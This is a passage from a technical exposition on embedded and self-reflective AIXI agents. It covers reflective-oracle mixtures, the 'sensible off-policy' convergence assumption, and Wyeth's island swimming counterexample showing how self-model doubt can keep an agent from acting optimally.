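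These results are much weaker in general environments, where agents see different things and do not know the rewards in advance. Even for agents with ordinary environment mixtures, Kalai and Lehrer could prove convergence only to a subjective version of correlated equilibrium, in which the agents' private histories act like correlated messages received before the game. Embedded agents reach a similar equilibrium, but dogmatic beliefs about deviations can persist here too. The paper proves that for every environment and every combination of deterministic policies, some beliefs make that combination a subjective embedded equilibrium. We therefore cannot infer much about the agents' rewards from convergence to such an equilibrium unless we also know something about their priors.

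### Self-reflective AIXI

Four months earlier, Wyeth had proposed a similar agent called self-reflective AIXI. It predicts the joint history with a universal mixture built with a reflective oracle, and chooses each action by the same rule as the embedded agent with $k = 1$. If machines with the oracle can generate both the environment and the agent's actions, including any interference with those actions, the agent's predictions merge fully with the truth.

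With the oracle, it hardly matters whether an agent uses one joint mixture or separate mixtures for policies and environments. Let $\psi$ be the environment mixture, $\zeta$ the policy mixture and $\xi$ now the joint mixture. A machine can draw actions from $\zeta$ and percepts from $\psi$, so their combination $\psi^\zeta$ is one of the hypotheses in $\xi$, and $\xi$ dominates it. Conversely, $\xi$'s percept forecasts define an environment in $\psi$'s class, which $\psi$ dominates, and its action forecasts define a policy in $\zeta$'s class, which $\zeta$ dominates. Multiplying these two dominance inequalities shows that $\psi^\zeta$ dominates $\xi$. Wyeth concludes that the choice between joint and separate mixtures is essentially an inductive bias, which experience can correct.

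Solomonoff's mixture can fail in the copying environment because it does not allow this recombination. With a reflective oracle, the class contains the missing hypothesis. The joint mixture therefore gives the correct percepts at least a fixed positive probability for every sequence of actions, however long or adversarial.

The agent can also learn that something interferes with its actions, as with the robot that has radiation-damaged memory. But it does not correct for a systematic distortion. If something always swaps two actions, the agent selects the one it wants carried out and gets the other. Wyeth considers this fairly reasonable, since a decision theory should specify which action is best for an agent that has control.

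### Sink or swim

Self-AIXI and the embedded agents with a fixed $k$ need an assumption about what would happen after actions they do not take. Let $\Delta(h)$ be the optimal value after $h$ minus the value of continuing as the agent's self-model predicts, both according to the agent's beliefs about percepts. Once the self-model is accurate on-policy, changing a single action can raise the expected value by at most some small amount $\beta$. It follows that

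$$\mathbb{E}\,\Delta(h) \le \beta + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_a \sum_e \xi(e \mid ha)\,\Delta(hae)\Bigr].$$

The right-hand side contains the gap after the worst possible action, but the proof requires the gap after the agent's own action. Catt and colleagues therefore assume that the agent is "sensible off-policy", meaning that from some time on, the expected gap after the worst action is at most $1 + \alpha$ times the expected gap after the agent's own action, where $1 + \alpha < 1/\gamma$. The expected gap is then at most $\beta/(1 - \gamma(1+\alpha))$, which goes to zero as $\beta$ does.

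This condition allows very little difference between the two gaps. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the gap after the worst action can be at most about 1% larger. The authors conjecture that Self-AIXI meets the condition except in some exotic classes.

Wyeth gives an example in which it fails. An agent on an island wants to reach a better one. It can easily swim there, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. The best policy is to jump in and swim. However, the agent does not assume that it will choose well later, so it jumps only if it expects to swim.

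Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.5 per step on its island and nothing at the step when it jumps. After that, it gets 1 per step if it swims and 0 if it sinks. The agent knows all this, but its self-model gives swimming after a jump a probability of only 0.4. With $\gamma = 0.99$, jumping has a normalised value of $0.99 \times 0.4 = 0.396$, compared with 0.5 for staying, so the agent stays. All the policies it considers possible also stay, so their weights never change. The agent predicts its actual behaviour perfectly and never learns that it would have swum. Ordinary AIXI would jump, because it plans the jump and the swim together.

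The optimal value on the island is 0.99, so the gap there is 0.49. After a jump, the optimal value is 1 and the self-model's value is 0.4, which leaves a gap of 0.6. This is 22% larger, far more than the condition allows. For a general probability $s$ of swimming, an agent that stays meets the condition only if

$$1 - s < \frac{0.99 - 0.5}{0.99}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad s > \frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 0.505.$$

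But this is exactly when jumping becomes better than staying. In this example, the assumption can hold only for an agent confident enough to jump, which supports Wyeth's complaint that it "essentially assumes the conclusion".

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* makes the same assumption for its agents with a fixed $k$. It describes finding classes that satisfy the condition as an open problem, and reports that Solomonoff mixtures do not satisfy it. This is a problem for the conjecture because universal mixtures are the case of most interest.

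The paper avoids the assumption by letting $k$ grow without limit. With $k = 2$, the agent on the island plans to jump and then swim, so it jumps. But a fixed $k$ is not enough in general, because if the crossing takes $k$ strokes and the agent doubts only the last one, it still stays on the island. As $k$ grows, the part of the future that depends on the self-model matters less, and the agent's policy becomes nearly optimal according to its own beliefs about percepts. Those beliefs may still be wrong about untried actions.

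An agent that plans its next $k$ actions assumes that it will carry them out, so if the robot in the irradiated room planned further ahead, it would again ignore what it has learned about its behaviour there. Wyeth sees an inherent trade-off between an agent trusting its later choices and being able to foresee that something may interfere with them.

### Accidental exploration and self-trust

Interference can also help an agent learn. Wyeth considers an agent whose actions are sometimes changed at random, so that every action always has at least a fixed probability $\delta$. Merging then makes the agent's value estimates correct in the limit for all actions, including those it would not choose, because the $e/p$ bound from the discussion of rare actions applies with $p$ at least $\delta$. The estimates also account for random changes to the agent's later actions. In the limit, the agent therefore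 chooses a nearly optimal action, given this interference.

Suppose chance replaces the island agent's choice with the other action 1% of the time. The agent then ends up in the water after about 100 steps on average, where it chooses to swim and succeeds with probability 0.99. If its self-model gave weight 0.4 to being a swimmer and 0.6 to being a sinker, each subject to the same 1% accident rate, one successful swim changes the odds to 66 to 1 in favour of being a swimmer. If there is a better island further on, the agent will now jump in deliberately. However much it has learned, though, it still sinks in 1% of crossings. Wyeth acknowledges that the assumption builds in exploration that the agent does not have to choose.

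Wyeth also tried to prove that an agent needs only sufficient trust in itself to act near-optimally. The theorem concerned a deterministic environment $\psi$ and an agent that gives a weight of at least $1 - \delta$ to the hypothesis that it is in $\psi$ and will act as self-reflective AIXI. For every $\varepsilon > 0$, a small enough $\delta$ was supposed to make the agent's policy $\varepsilon$-optimal. Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken. The proof replaces the agent's value estimates for later actions with the best achievable values, but the agent may underestimate actions that its policy would not take.

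The island agent shows why more self-trust does not help. Suppose it is 99.9% certain of the correct hypothesis about its own policy, which is to stay. This hypothesis assigns probability zero to jumping, so conditioning on a jump removes it. The forecast after a jump depends only on the hypotheses that held the remaining 0.1%, and if they give swimming a probability of 0.4, the agent stays on the island as before. The same happens however small the remaining weight is. If the self-model were exactly right after every history, including those the agent never reaches, choosing the best next action each time would make the agent optimal. Wyeth suggests that a "cooperative" oracle might repair the theorem, but he does not think the theorem is true as stated.
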